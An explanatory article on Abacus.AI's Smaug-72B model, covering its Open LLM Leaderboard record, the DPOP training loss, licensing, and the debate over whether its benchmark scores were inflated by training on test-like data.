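# Smaug-72B: Abacus.AI's open-weight model and its first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard

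## The February 2024 release and the score above 80

Smaug-72B is a large language model that the startup Abacus.AI released in February 2024. It has about 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to predict the next piece of text. It shares its name with the dragon in Tolkien's *The Hobbit*. That month the model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran, with an average of 80.48 out of 100 over six tests. It was the first open-weight model to average above 80 there.

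An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A proprietary model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, stays on its owner's computers, and people can use it only through the owner's service. A model that is free to download may still be too large to run at home. One commenter on Slashdot's *Meet 'Smaug-72B'* (2024) put the file at about 130 gigabytes. Another replied that a less precise copy, which stores each parameter in 5 bits instead of 16, takes up about 40 gigabytes.

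Smaug-72B is a fine-tune, which means it was made by taking an existing model, called the base model, and training it further on a smaller set of data. Few groups can afford to train a model of this size from scratch, but many more can afford to fine-tune one. To find out whether the extra training helped, developers run both models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and compare their percentage scores.

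### How the leaderboard worked

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for download, built the leaderboard after its staff tried to reproduce the published results of several models and found it nearly impossible. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers often gave scores without any code that others could run, or chose prompts and settings that raised their own model's score. The leaderboard instead tested every model on the same questions, in the same order and on the same hardware, using one fixed version of the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a testing program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Anyone could submit an open-weight model, which then waited in a queue until Hugging Face's computing cluster had spare capacity. Hugging Face tested more than 7,500 models in about a year.

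Using the same testing program for every model matters because scores can vary widely between programs. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an early Hugging Face investigation, compared three programs for running the same test on the same set of models. Meta's LLaMA-65B got 63.7% with the test's original code and 48.8% with the version of the Harness then in use, and the order of the models also changed. Hugging Face then moved to an updated Harness, which volunteers had rewritten to match the original code. Scores on the leaderboard were therefore comparable with each other, but not necessarily with scores from a company's own paper.

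The ranking began with four tests. In the autumn of 2023 Hugging Face added three harder ones, which it described in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023). One of the three, a reading test called DROP, gave most models less than 10 points out of 100. That looked like a fault in the test, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP went looking for it. By February 2024 DROP no longer counted, which left six:

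- **ARC** (AI2 Reasoning Challenge): grade-school science questions with a choice of answers.
- **HellaSwag**: short descriptions of a scene, each with several possible continuations, of which one makes sense. People get about 95% right, according to Intel, which ran the same tests on a leaderboard of its own.
- **MMLU** (Massive Multitask Language Understanding): four-choice questions from 57 fields. One asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell.
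- **TruthfulQA**: questions that invite a popular misconception, where the model scores by favoring the true answers.
- **Winogrande**: sentences with a gap and two candidates to fill it, which common sense has to decide between.
- **GSM8K**: grade-school math problems in words.

GSM8K is the only test on which the model has to write out an answer. On the other five, the program computes the score from the model's probability for each listed answer. Anyone with the weights can obtain those probabilities, but the services that sell access to proprietary models do not always reveal them. The leaderboard ranked no proprietary models. On every test except TruthfulQA, the model also sees solved examples before each question: 25 for ARC, 10 for HellaSwag and five for each of the others.

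The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of their six percentages. This average is slightly odd because blind guessing scores about 25 points on MMLU and about 50 on Winogrande but nothing on GSM8K. Hugging Face didn't correct for guessing until it replaced this version of the leaderboard later in 2024.

### From Qwen-72B to Smaug-72B

Abacus.AI was the third organization to work on the model, after Alibaba and Moreh, a company that makes software for training large models. Alibaba's Qwen team had released Qwen-72B a few months earlier. Moreh first trained it on examples of good answers using LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones. Moreh then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to train the result on preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected). This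 produced MoMo-72B-lora-1.8.7-DPO. Abacus.AI trained that model further with DPOP, its own variant of DPO, and released the result as Smaug-72B-v0.1.

All three models went through the leaderboard, so it is possible to see who added what. An automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, in *Adding Evaluation Results*, posted the scores for Qwen-72B. The others come from the developers' own pages, Moreh's *MoMo-72B-lora-1.8.7-DPO* and Abacus AI's *Smaug arrives!*

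| Test | Qwen-72B | MoMo-72B | Smaug-72B | Smaug's gain over MoMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 65.19 | 70.82 | 76.02 | 5.20 |
| HellaSwag | 85.94 | 85.96 | 89.27 | 3.31 |
| MMLU | 77.37 | 77.13 | 77.15 | 0.02 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.19 | 74.71 | 76.67 | 1.96 |
| Winogrande | 82.48 | 84.06 | 85.08 | 1.02 |
| GSM8K | 70.43 | 78.62 | 78.70 | 0.08 |
| **Average** | **73.60** | **78.55** | **80.48** | **1.93** |

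Smaug-72B scores 6.88 points higher than Qwen-72B. Moreh's MoMo, Smaug's parent model, had already gained 4.95 of those points. Abacus.AI described Smaug as "nearly 2% better" than the next-best model. Smaug leads MoMo by 1.93 points, so the next-best model was probably MoMo or one with a similar score.

Moreh's gains came mostly on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Almost three quarters of Abacus.AI's gains came on ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that the company had also turned into training data. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, neither company changed the score much, and Smaug-72B finished slightly below the Qwen model that both had started from.

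Smaug-72B's record score was only just above 80. Its six test scores add up to 482.89, for an average of 80.48. That total is 2.89 points more than an average of 80 requires, so a drop of 2.89 points on any one test would have brought the average down to exactly 80. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, that is about 38 more wrong answers. Smaug-72B needed its gains over MoMo on both ARC and HellaSwag to pass 80. With MoMo's ARC score it would have averaged 79.6, and with MoMo's HellaSwag score 79.9.

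Abacus.AI was still clearly ahead of the field on the published measure, and the highest average in Hugging Face's archive of the old leaderboard is only 81.3. But 80 is just a round number, and nothing in the tests changes at that score. MoMo had already come within a point and a half of it.

### The press coverage

The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 February, when a user named bkieser left a compliment, titled *Great name!*, on the model's page. The main press report came from the technology site VentureBeat, which called Smaug-72B the new king of "open-source AI". The article described it as the first and only "open-source" model to average more than 80. It also reported that Smaug-72B beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, on several popular benchmarks, but gave no figures for either rival.

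Much of VentureBeat's article relied on posts by Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of Abacus.AI. Reddy wrote that the model was at the top of the leaderboard with the first average of 80, and concluded that it was the "world's best open-source foundation model". Six tests are weak support for that conclusion. "Foundation model" is also a generous term, since it usually means the large pretrained model that others adapt, which here was Alibaba's Qwen-72B. The article did say near the top that Smaug-72B was a fine-tune of Qwen-72B, but it did not mention Moreh, whose model Abacus.AI had actually started from.

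Reddy also wrote that the company's techniques "specifically target reasoning and math skills" and that this "explains the high GSM8K scores". The table above does not support this. MoMo already had 78.62 on GSM8K and Smaug-72B got 78.70, a difference of one problem out of 1,319, so the high score came from MoMo. The techniques may still have helped with other kinds of reasoning. The gain of 5.20 points on ARC would fit that, but it would fit training on ARC-style questions just as well. Reddy promised a paper with the details, which came out the same month, and said that Abacus.AI would next apply the method to some of Mistral's best models.

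The article originally called GPT-3.5 an open-source model, an error VentureBeat corrected on 7 February 2024. Slashdot, a technology news site, reposted the opening paragraphs the same day with the old wording, which also called Mistral Medium open-source. The uncorrected version obscured the article's point that free models were catching up with commercial ones, because it presented Smaug-72B as beating two other open-source models.

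Other coverage seems to have relied on this one article. The chipmaker NVIDIA offered a version of Smaug-72B tuned for its hardware and promoted the model in *Solve Complex AI Tasks with Leaderboard-Topping Smaug 72B*. In a sentence very close to VentureBeat's, NVIDIA wrote that the model beat some of the most advanced proprietary models on several benchmarks, "including GSM8K". It referred readers to the Open LLM Leaderboard for details, but the leaderboard listed no proprietary models.

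Readers' comments were less enthusiastic than the articles. One Slashdot reader was more impressed by models a fifth of the size that scored almost as high, "probably within error". Another warned that anyone can download the test questions and train on them. A user called distantquant soon opened a thread on the model's page titled *Model is Overaligned, Unusable and gamed for the leaderboard*. Abacus.AI staff disputed its claims.

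### Had open-weight models caught up?

VentureBeat wrote, fairly cautiously, that "open-source AI may soon rival Big Tech's capabilities", and noted that Smaug-72B fell short of the 90 to 100 points the article treated as a sign of human-level performance. But its evidence for "soon" was that the model had beaten GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium, which were convenient rivals. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT of November 2022, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. If parity means that open-weight models perform as well as the best proprietary models of the same date, the relevant comparison, which the article did not make, is with GPT-4.

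MMLU allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's models. In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI reported MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5, with five solved examples per question, as on the leaderboard. Smaug-72B scored 77.15%, about 7 points above GPT-3.5, which supports what VentureBeat reported, and 9.25 points below GPT-4, which was then eleven months old. Smaug-72B got about five questions wrong for every three that GPT-4 got wrong.

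A leaderboard score and a company's own figure may not be directly comparable, because the testing method affects the result. LLaMA-65B's score moved by 15 points when Hugging Face changed the testing program, which is more than the whole gap between Smaug-72B and GPT-4. That was a bad case involving the old version of the Harness, and the leaderboard had since switched to the version rewritten to agree with the original code. OpenAI may have used prompts that suited its own model, so the true gap could be some points smaller, but only a large and one-sided error would close it altogether.

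A second problem with treating Smaug-72B as a step toward parity is that it inherited its MMLU score from Qwen-72B, which scored slightly higher at 77.37%. On this test, open-weight models were no closer to GPT-4 in February 2024 than when Alibaba released Qwen-72B. Abacus.AI and Moreh improved performance on the other tests, but the coverage did not compare those scores with those of proprietary models. Beating GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium was also not unusual by then, as the same VentureBeat article reported that Alibaba's newly released Qwen 1.5 models beat both.

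### The license

Reddy's sentence also called the model "open-source", and Abacus.AI later changed the license it listed. A user named LoneStriker, who publishes compressed copies of other people's models, preserved an early version of the model's page in *Smaug-72B-v0.1-AWQ*. That version lists the test results as "coming soon" and the license as MIT, which lets people do nearly anything with a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Moreh also labeled MoMo as MIT-licensed, so Abacus.AI may have carried the label over. Abacus.AI later wrote in its documentation that Qwen's license applies because Smaug-72B is ultimately based on Qwen-72B.

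That license is Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement 2023* (2023), named after the Chinese name for Qwen. It lets people use, copy, change and distribute the model for free anywhere in the world, including commercially. But it has two restrictions that the MIT license lacks. Anyone whose commercial product has more than 100 million monthly active users must ask Alibaba Cloud for permission, and nobody may use the model or its output to improve another large language model unless that model is Qwen or derived from it.

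The user limit would have affected only a handful of very large companies. The second restriction would have affected much smaller developers too, because developers commonly use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one. Someone who trusted the early MIT label and used Smaug-72B's answers to train, say, a version of Meta's Llama would have unknowingly broken Alibaba's terms. Alibaba's agreement lets developers put different terms, such as MIT's, on their own modifications, but only if they otherwise comply with the agreement and give every recipient a copy of it.

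The license also requires developers to mark the files they have changed. A user who sues over intellectual property in the model loses the license. A user who breaches the terms may also lose it, and would then have to delete the model. Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. The ScanCode database of software licenses lists Alibaba Cloud's license under "Proprietary Free".

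On 7 February, a Slashdot reader wrote that calling the model open source was "kind of a stretch", because its terms resembled those of Meta's Llama 2 and a successful project would have to negotiate with Alibaba, "who holds all the cards". Another reader doubted that a court would enforce the rule about outputs, because machine-written text may have no copyright owner.

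## How the model was trained

Abacus.AI made its own preference pairs and changed the usual training method, DPO, to turn Moreh's MoMo-72B into Smaug-72B. It had found that DPO can make a model less likely to give the answers marked as preferred in the pairs.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Before DPO, developers with preference pairs usually turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses them in two stages. First they train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, until it scores preferred answers above rejected ones. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving away from the starting model stops the language model from drifting toward strange text that happens to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,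 called this procedure complex and often unstable. They showed that one stage is enough, in four steps:

1. Assume that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, that probability is σ(first score − second score). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and equal scores give 50%.
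2. For any set of scores, a known formula gives the best language model that the second stage of RLHF could produce. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its start.
3. Solving that formula for the score gives β times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. This term is very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over all possible answers.
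4. The first step uses only the difference between two scores, so the expensive term cancels out.

This leaves a quantity called the implicit reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model. The reward is zero at the start, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is then:

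DPO loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, although the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that DPO still learns a reward model at its core. The language model itself also serves as the reward model.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is larger for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could ruin the model. They tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, and it did at least as well as the older methods. They did not test it on mathematics.

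### How a preferred answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It falls if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but also if both answers become less likely and the rejected one drops by the larger factor. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes this possibility, and in the experiments of *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell after DPO. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so any probability the pair loses goes to answers that nobody has rated.

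Each training step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, but both pushes act on the same parameters. If the model produces the two answers in much the same way, pushing the rejected one down also lowers the preferred one, and this effect can outweigh the upward push.

Abacus AI expected the problem mainly where the two answers have a low edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one into the other. Mathematics is the obvious case, because a wrong solution may differ from the right one by a single number. For example, the preferred answer might be "She sells 6 boxes of 7 eggs, which makes 42 eggs in total", and the rejected answer might have 43 in place of 42. A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive word. The words before the number are identical in both answers, so they cancel out of the loss and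 DPO does nothing to keep them likely. After the number, DPO raises the probability of the same few words in one answer and lowers it in the other, in almost the same context. Only the number gives a clear signal. The model can therefore get better at choosing 42 over 43 while becoming less likely to write the correct solution.

### The DPOP loss

DPOP subtracts a penalty inside the σ:

DPOP loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ·max(0, −r(preferred)))

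As long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is zero and DPOP is the same as DPO. If the answer becomes less likely than that, the penalty grows with the size of the drop, at a rate set by λ. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, used λ = 5 and gave this as the original developers' setting.

In a small example with β = 1 and λ = 5, the model starts with a probability of 0.4 for the preferred answer and 0.1 for the rejected one.

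| Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.000001 | 0.80 | 0.00002 | 0.0006 |

In the second row, the probability of the preferred answer has halved, so its reward is log 0.5, or −0.693. The probability of the rejected answer has fallen to a tenth, for a reward of −2.30. The difference is 1.61, which lowers the DPO loss to 0.18. By that measure the model has improved a lot, although it now gives the right answer half as often. DPOP subtracts another 5 × 0.693 = 3.47 from the difference, leaving −1.86. This raises the loss to 2.00, so training with DPOP would steer away from this result.

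The third row shows the limit of the penalty. The preferred answer is still at 0.2, but the rejected one has dropped to one in a million, which is enough to bring the DPOP loss almost to zero. While the preferred answer is below its starting level, the expression inside the σ is 6·r(preferred) − r(rejected), so a 64-fold fall in the rejected answer (2 to the sixth power) makes up for halving the preferred one. In this example, the DPOP loss is back below its starting value once the rejected answer falls under about 0.0016.

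That threshold is the same for any β, but the size of the loss changes with β. With β = 0.1, a more common choice, the last DPOP loss in the table would be 0.39 instead of 0.0006. That is still below the starting 0.69, but training would keep pushing the preferred answer's probability back up much harder than with β = 1. DPOP penalizes a drop in that probability but does not rule it out.

### The training data

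Abacus.AI made preference-pair versions of the datasets ARC, HellaSwag and MetaMath, the last of which is a collection of math problems with worked solutions. Multiple-choice questions like those in ARC and HellaSwag are easy to convert, because the correct option can serve as the preferred answer and a wrong option as the rejected one. ARC and HellaSwag are also leaderboard tests, which led to a dispute over whether using them was fair. Abacus.AI also used DPOP and the new datasets to train a smaller model, Smaug-34B, which averaged 77.29 on the same six tests.

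Abacus AI claimed that DPOP avoids DPO's failure and "significantly outperforms DPO across a wide variety of datasets and downstream tasks". The company said it was surprised that this held even for datasets whose paired answers differ in many words, where it had not expected DPO to have much trouble.

Smaug-72B's leaderboard scores are not good evidence for this claim. Smaug differs from MoMo in both its loss and its data, and the repository has no scores for a version trained on the same pairs with ordinary DPO, so the improvement could be due to the new data alone. If DPOP mainly fixes a problem with mathematical pairs, the GSM8K score should also have improved, but nearly all the gains came on other tests. Moreh's earlier training may already have achieved most of the possible improvement on GSM8K.

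### Similar answers and lost refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and looked for its cause. They began by training a model with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open-weight model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell at one point from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply early in training. "No" and "Never" have no words in common, so a low edit distance cannot be the whole explanation.

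Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent the text so far. The more the embeddings of the two answers point in the same direction, the more the preferred answer's probability tends to fall along with the rejected one's. To measure this, they add up the embeddings within each answer and take the inner product of the two sums, which is large when the sums are long and point the same way. Subtracting the squared length of the preferred answer's sum gives the CHES score, short for centered hidden embedding similarity.

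Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat answers. They ranked the answer pairs by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the preferred answers gained probability in almost every group, including those with the most similar wording. These results narrow Abacus.AI's explanation but don't overturn it, because Razin and colleagues accept that a small edit distance can cause the problem in controlled settings, and two solutions that differ by one number probably also have similar embeddings.

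In another experiment, they used DPO to train two chat models solely to refuse unsafe prompts. They had each model answer every prompt twice and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals and a reward model picked the preferred one, so much of the training taught the models to favor one refusal over another. The training lowered the refusal rate of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Google's Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

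Razin and colleagues then compared two remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. The second filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Both prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though the preferred answers still lost probability. For the Llama model, the preferred answers' average log-probability fell by 27.7 with filtering and rose by 28.6 with the supervised term.

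This result raises a doubt about the idea behind DPOP, that any fall in the preferred answer's probability is a fault. If a refusal becomes less likely because the model now words its refusals differently, the change does no harm. Abacus.AI's concern makes more sense in mathematics, where most other answers are wrong. Razin and colleagues did not train any model with DPOP, so their comparison between filtering and a supervised term may not apply to it. They cover DPOP only in a theoretical appendix, where they find that extra weight on the preferred answer helps to raise its probability.

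### Direct tests of DPOP

Cho and colleagues trained models with DPOP, using their own implementation because their software library did not include it. They argue that DPOP keeps the basic flaw of DPO. If the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, the loss reaches its minimum whatever nonzero probability the preferred answer has. The last row of the worked example is a step toward that case.

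Their experiments only partly support this. In a toy problem with four prompts and four possible answers to each, DPOP kept the probability of the preferred answers from falling but hardly raised it, and some of the unrated answers became more likely. The result was better with a real language model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO made both the preferred and rejected answers less likely, whereas DPOP made the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as Abacus.AI designed it to do. DPOP also kept the model closer to where it had started. Training did not reach the bad solution that the formula allows.

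A higher probability for the preferred answers does not guarantee good answers. Cho and colleagues asked the DPOP model from this run to solve X² + 3 = 12. It calculated 12 − 3 as 8, gave X as 0.8 and reported 95% confidence. The DPO model kept repeating one line of algebra.

They trained on the full datasets for their benchmark comparison. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. BDPO, their own alternative to DPOP, limits how much training can reduce the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely.

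| Test | Model size | DPO | DPO with supervised term | DPOP | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.5 billion | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval | 7 billion | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

DPOP beat DPO by 1.21 points on IFEval with the small model but lost by 0.27 with the larger one. On GSM8K it was ahead by 1.59 points, or about 21 problems. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of this size could be partly chance, and they had a method of their own to promote. Still, DPOP took no longer to train than DPO, so even a small gain in mathematics would be worth having. These results are much weaker than the significant advantage across many datasets that Abacus.AI claimed. Even the larger model, on which DPOP showed no benefit, was only about a tenth the size of Smaug-72B.

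Newer results for DPOP may concern a different method. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) uses the same acronym for a method that penalizes the answer the starting model would have given by itself. That method's good results do not apply to Abacus.AI's loss. Abacus.AI switched to a different training method for its 2026 Smaug models.

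## What the leaderboard score did and did not measure

Users of Hugging Face soon noticed that Abacus.AI had turned two of the leaderboard's tests, ARC and HellaSwag, into training data. In a thread titled *Model is Overaligned, Unusable and gamed for the leaderboard*, the user distantquant said several people had described the model as "barely usable", and suspected that Abacus.AI had built it to win the ranking, either by cheating or out of ignorance. A commenter pointed to two datasets on the company's profile, ARC_DPO_FewShot and HellaSwag_DPO_FewShot, and asked why it had test datasets there. In a separate thread, *Add Smaug 72B*, a tester who had been getting poor answers from the model found the same two datasets and concluded, "They literally trained it on the test dataset."

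Abacus.AI replied that it had built Smaug to explore DPOP and use it to improve reasoning, and had paid less attention to conversation. It said the two datasets were processed versions of the training and validation parts of ARC and HellaSwag.

Benchmarks often come in three parts: one for training, one for checking progress during development (the validation part) and one for the final test. The leaderboard took its ARC questions from the test part, so the reply, if true, is a complete answer for ARC, but not for HellaSwag. The Language Model Evaluation Harness scores models on HellaSwag's validation questions because the benchmark's creators never published the answers to the test part. If Abacus.AI trained on HellaSwag's validation part, it trained on the questions the leaderboard used.

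The reply described what the datasets contained, which may differ from what the company trained on. Developers normally leave the validation part out of training, and a model trained on those questions would probably have scored well above 89.27. The critics' only evidence was the datasets' names, and nobody in either thread showed that a leaderboard question had been used in training. The evidence supports the milder charge that Abacus.AI trained the model on the same kind of question, though some doubt remains about HellaSwag.

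### Training on the same kind of question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They do not regard it as misconduct, but found that it can raise scores a great deal. Among the 56 base models they compared, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K for the same amount of computing power. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, and both gaps shrank to about half a point.

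In a second experiment they trained only the older models on this material, for one pass, and their GSM8K scores rose by an average of 22 points. The math problems came from Orca-Math and MetaMath, and MetaMath is also one of the three sources of Abacus.AI's preference pairs. A member of the MetaMath project wrote in a Hugging Face discussion that all of its data came from the training sets of GSM8K and another benchmark, MATH. That rules out direct copying of test questions, although *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that datasets derived from a benchmark can contaminate a model without any exact match.

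Training on MetaMath data barely helped Smaug-72B, which solved only one more GSM8K problem than MoMo. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models gain much less than older ones from extra training on task-relevant data, probably because they have already had a lot of it. The models Smaug was built from may have had such training early, since Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pretraining.

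The leaderboard scored ARC and HellaSwag by the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers. DPOP training on pairs of right and wrong answers therefore adjusted almost the same quantity. The 5.20-point gain on ARC could have come from learning some science or just from getting better at ranking short answers in this format.

Question format alone can affect scores a lot. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored ARC and HellaSwag using the leaderboard's method, newer models had no advantage over older ones. When they rewrote the same questions to list all the options in the prompt, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorizing the questions should have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple choice is the better explanation for the lead.

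"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. It draws an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organizers eventually let everyone train that way. For Smaug-72B, this would mean training Qwen-72B and MoMo on the same ARC and HellaSwag questions, then measuring how much of Smaug's lead remained.

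### The contamination detector

Abacus.AI also answered its critics with results from a contamination detector. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which is based on the idea that text a model has never seen usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, while text from its training data contains fewer. The detector averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the least probable 20% of words in a passage. A high average suggests that the model trained on the passage.

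Shi and colleagues tested this method on Wikipedia pages about events. Half the pages were old enough to be in the training data, and half described events from 2023 onward, which the models could not have seen. Given one page of each kind, the method would pick the older one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked better on longer passages, and GSM8K problems are only a few sentences long.

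Abacus.AI ran a program based on this research, with the small model Llama-7B as a reference for comparison. The program gives each benchmark a figure between 0 and 1. According to its developers, a figure above 0.85 makes it "highly likely" that the model trained on the dataset. Abacus AI published these results:

| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaug-72B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
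| MoMo-72B | 0.20 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.89 |

Smaug-72B has the highest possible contamination score on GSM8K. But Meta's Llama-2-70B also exceeds the threshold, and Abacus.AI included it to show that high scores are common on GSM8K. A Hugging Face user ran the same detection program on many leaderboard models and reported the results (Yeyito, *Tool*). The base model Mistral-7B scored 0.91, while some of its fine-tunes scored only 0.7 to 0.8, which is odd because fine-tuning cannot undo what the base model trained on. Another user suspected that adapting a model to a task's format would by itself raise the score.

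Yeyito asked people not to use the results to accuse anyone of cheating, and discussed the program's faults in *Worries that I have with this implementation*. A reader there could not find the 0.85 threshold in the paper and doubted that the program computed the paper's measure. Yeyito replied that the threshold came from the code of Weijia Shi, the paper's first author. Yeyito had also tried the program on models known to be clean or contaminated and found it accurate for TruthfulQA, MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, a list that did not include GSM8K.

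So the 1.00 is poor evidence that Smaug-72B trained on GSM8K's test problems. It isn't evidence against this either, because MoMo already had 1.00, and the figure could not have risen even if Abacus.AI had added every test problem to its data. If there was contamination, at least some of it probably came from Moreh or Alibaba, since Smaug inherited nearly all of its GSM8K score.

The ARC figure is more useful. It stayed at 0.20 after Abacus.AI's training, which fits the company's statement that it avoided the test questions. Abacus.AI gave no figure for HellaSwag, where one would have been most useful.

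### New problems in the style of GSM8K

A better way to check for inflated scores is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched the set, called GSM1k, to GSM8K by the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

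They also checked that the two sets were alike. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the GSM1k problems than of the GSM8K ones, so a model's lower score on GSM1k should not be due to harder questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models with a version of the Harness and five solved examples, much as the leaderboard did. The largest drop from GSM8K to the new problems was 8 points, though an earlier version of the paper had put it at 13. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored no lower on the new problems. Several lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did much worse, which Zhang and colleagues took as a sign that their developers were mainly gaming GSM8K.

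The GSM1k study did not test Smaug-72B, MoMo or any Qwen model, so it does not show whether Smaug's score was inflated. It does help interpret the detector's results. Llama-2-70B scored 55.2% on GSM8K and 54.4% on GSM1k, a difference well within what chance could produce, so the detector's 0.89 for that model is not evidence that its score was inflated.

In the same study, Xwin-Math-70B, which its developers fine-tuned from Llama-2-70B on math, fell from 80.6% to 77.2%. If Smaug-72B's GSM8K score were also 3.4 points too high, correcting it would lower the model's leaderboard average to 79.9. An 8-point correction would lower the average to 79.1. In either case, Smaug-72B would no longer be the first model to average above 80. It would probably still rank first, because MoMo had almost the same GSM8K score and would presumably fall too.

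Contamination explained only part of the drops. Models that gave the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to lose more on the new problems, but the correlation was just 0.36. One math model had the second-largest drop but gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on it, and a low reading from a contamination detector would not rule out either practice.

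Even the models with inflated scores could do math. Microsoft's small Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them. Smaug-72B may also have been a good model with an inflated score.

### Results on other tests

Critics also argued that Smaug-72B did worse on tests outside the leaderboard. distantquant compared it with Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, on MT-Bench and EQ-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. In EQ-Bench, a model judges how strongly the characters in a dialogue feel various emotions.

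On MT-Bench, Abacus.AI measured an average of 7.76 for Smaug-72B, with 8.18 for first answers and 7.34 for follow-ups. distantquant cited a score of 8.4 for Miqu from a Twitter post. Abacus.AI took the first-turn score as a sign that Smaug could reason but was weaker at conversation. That is plausible, but 8.18 is below Miqu's average, and weaker follow-up answers are a drawback in ordinary use.

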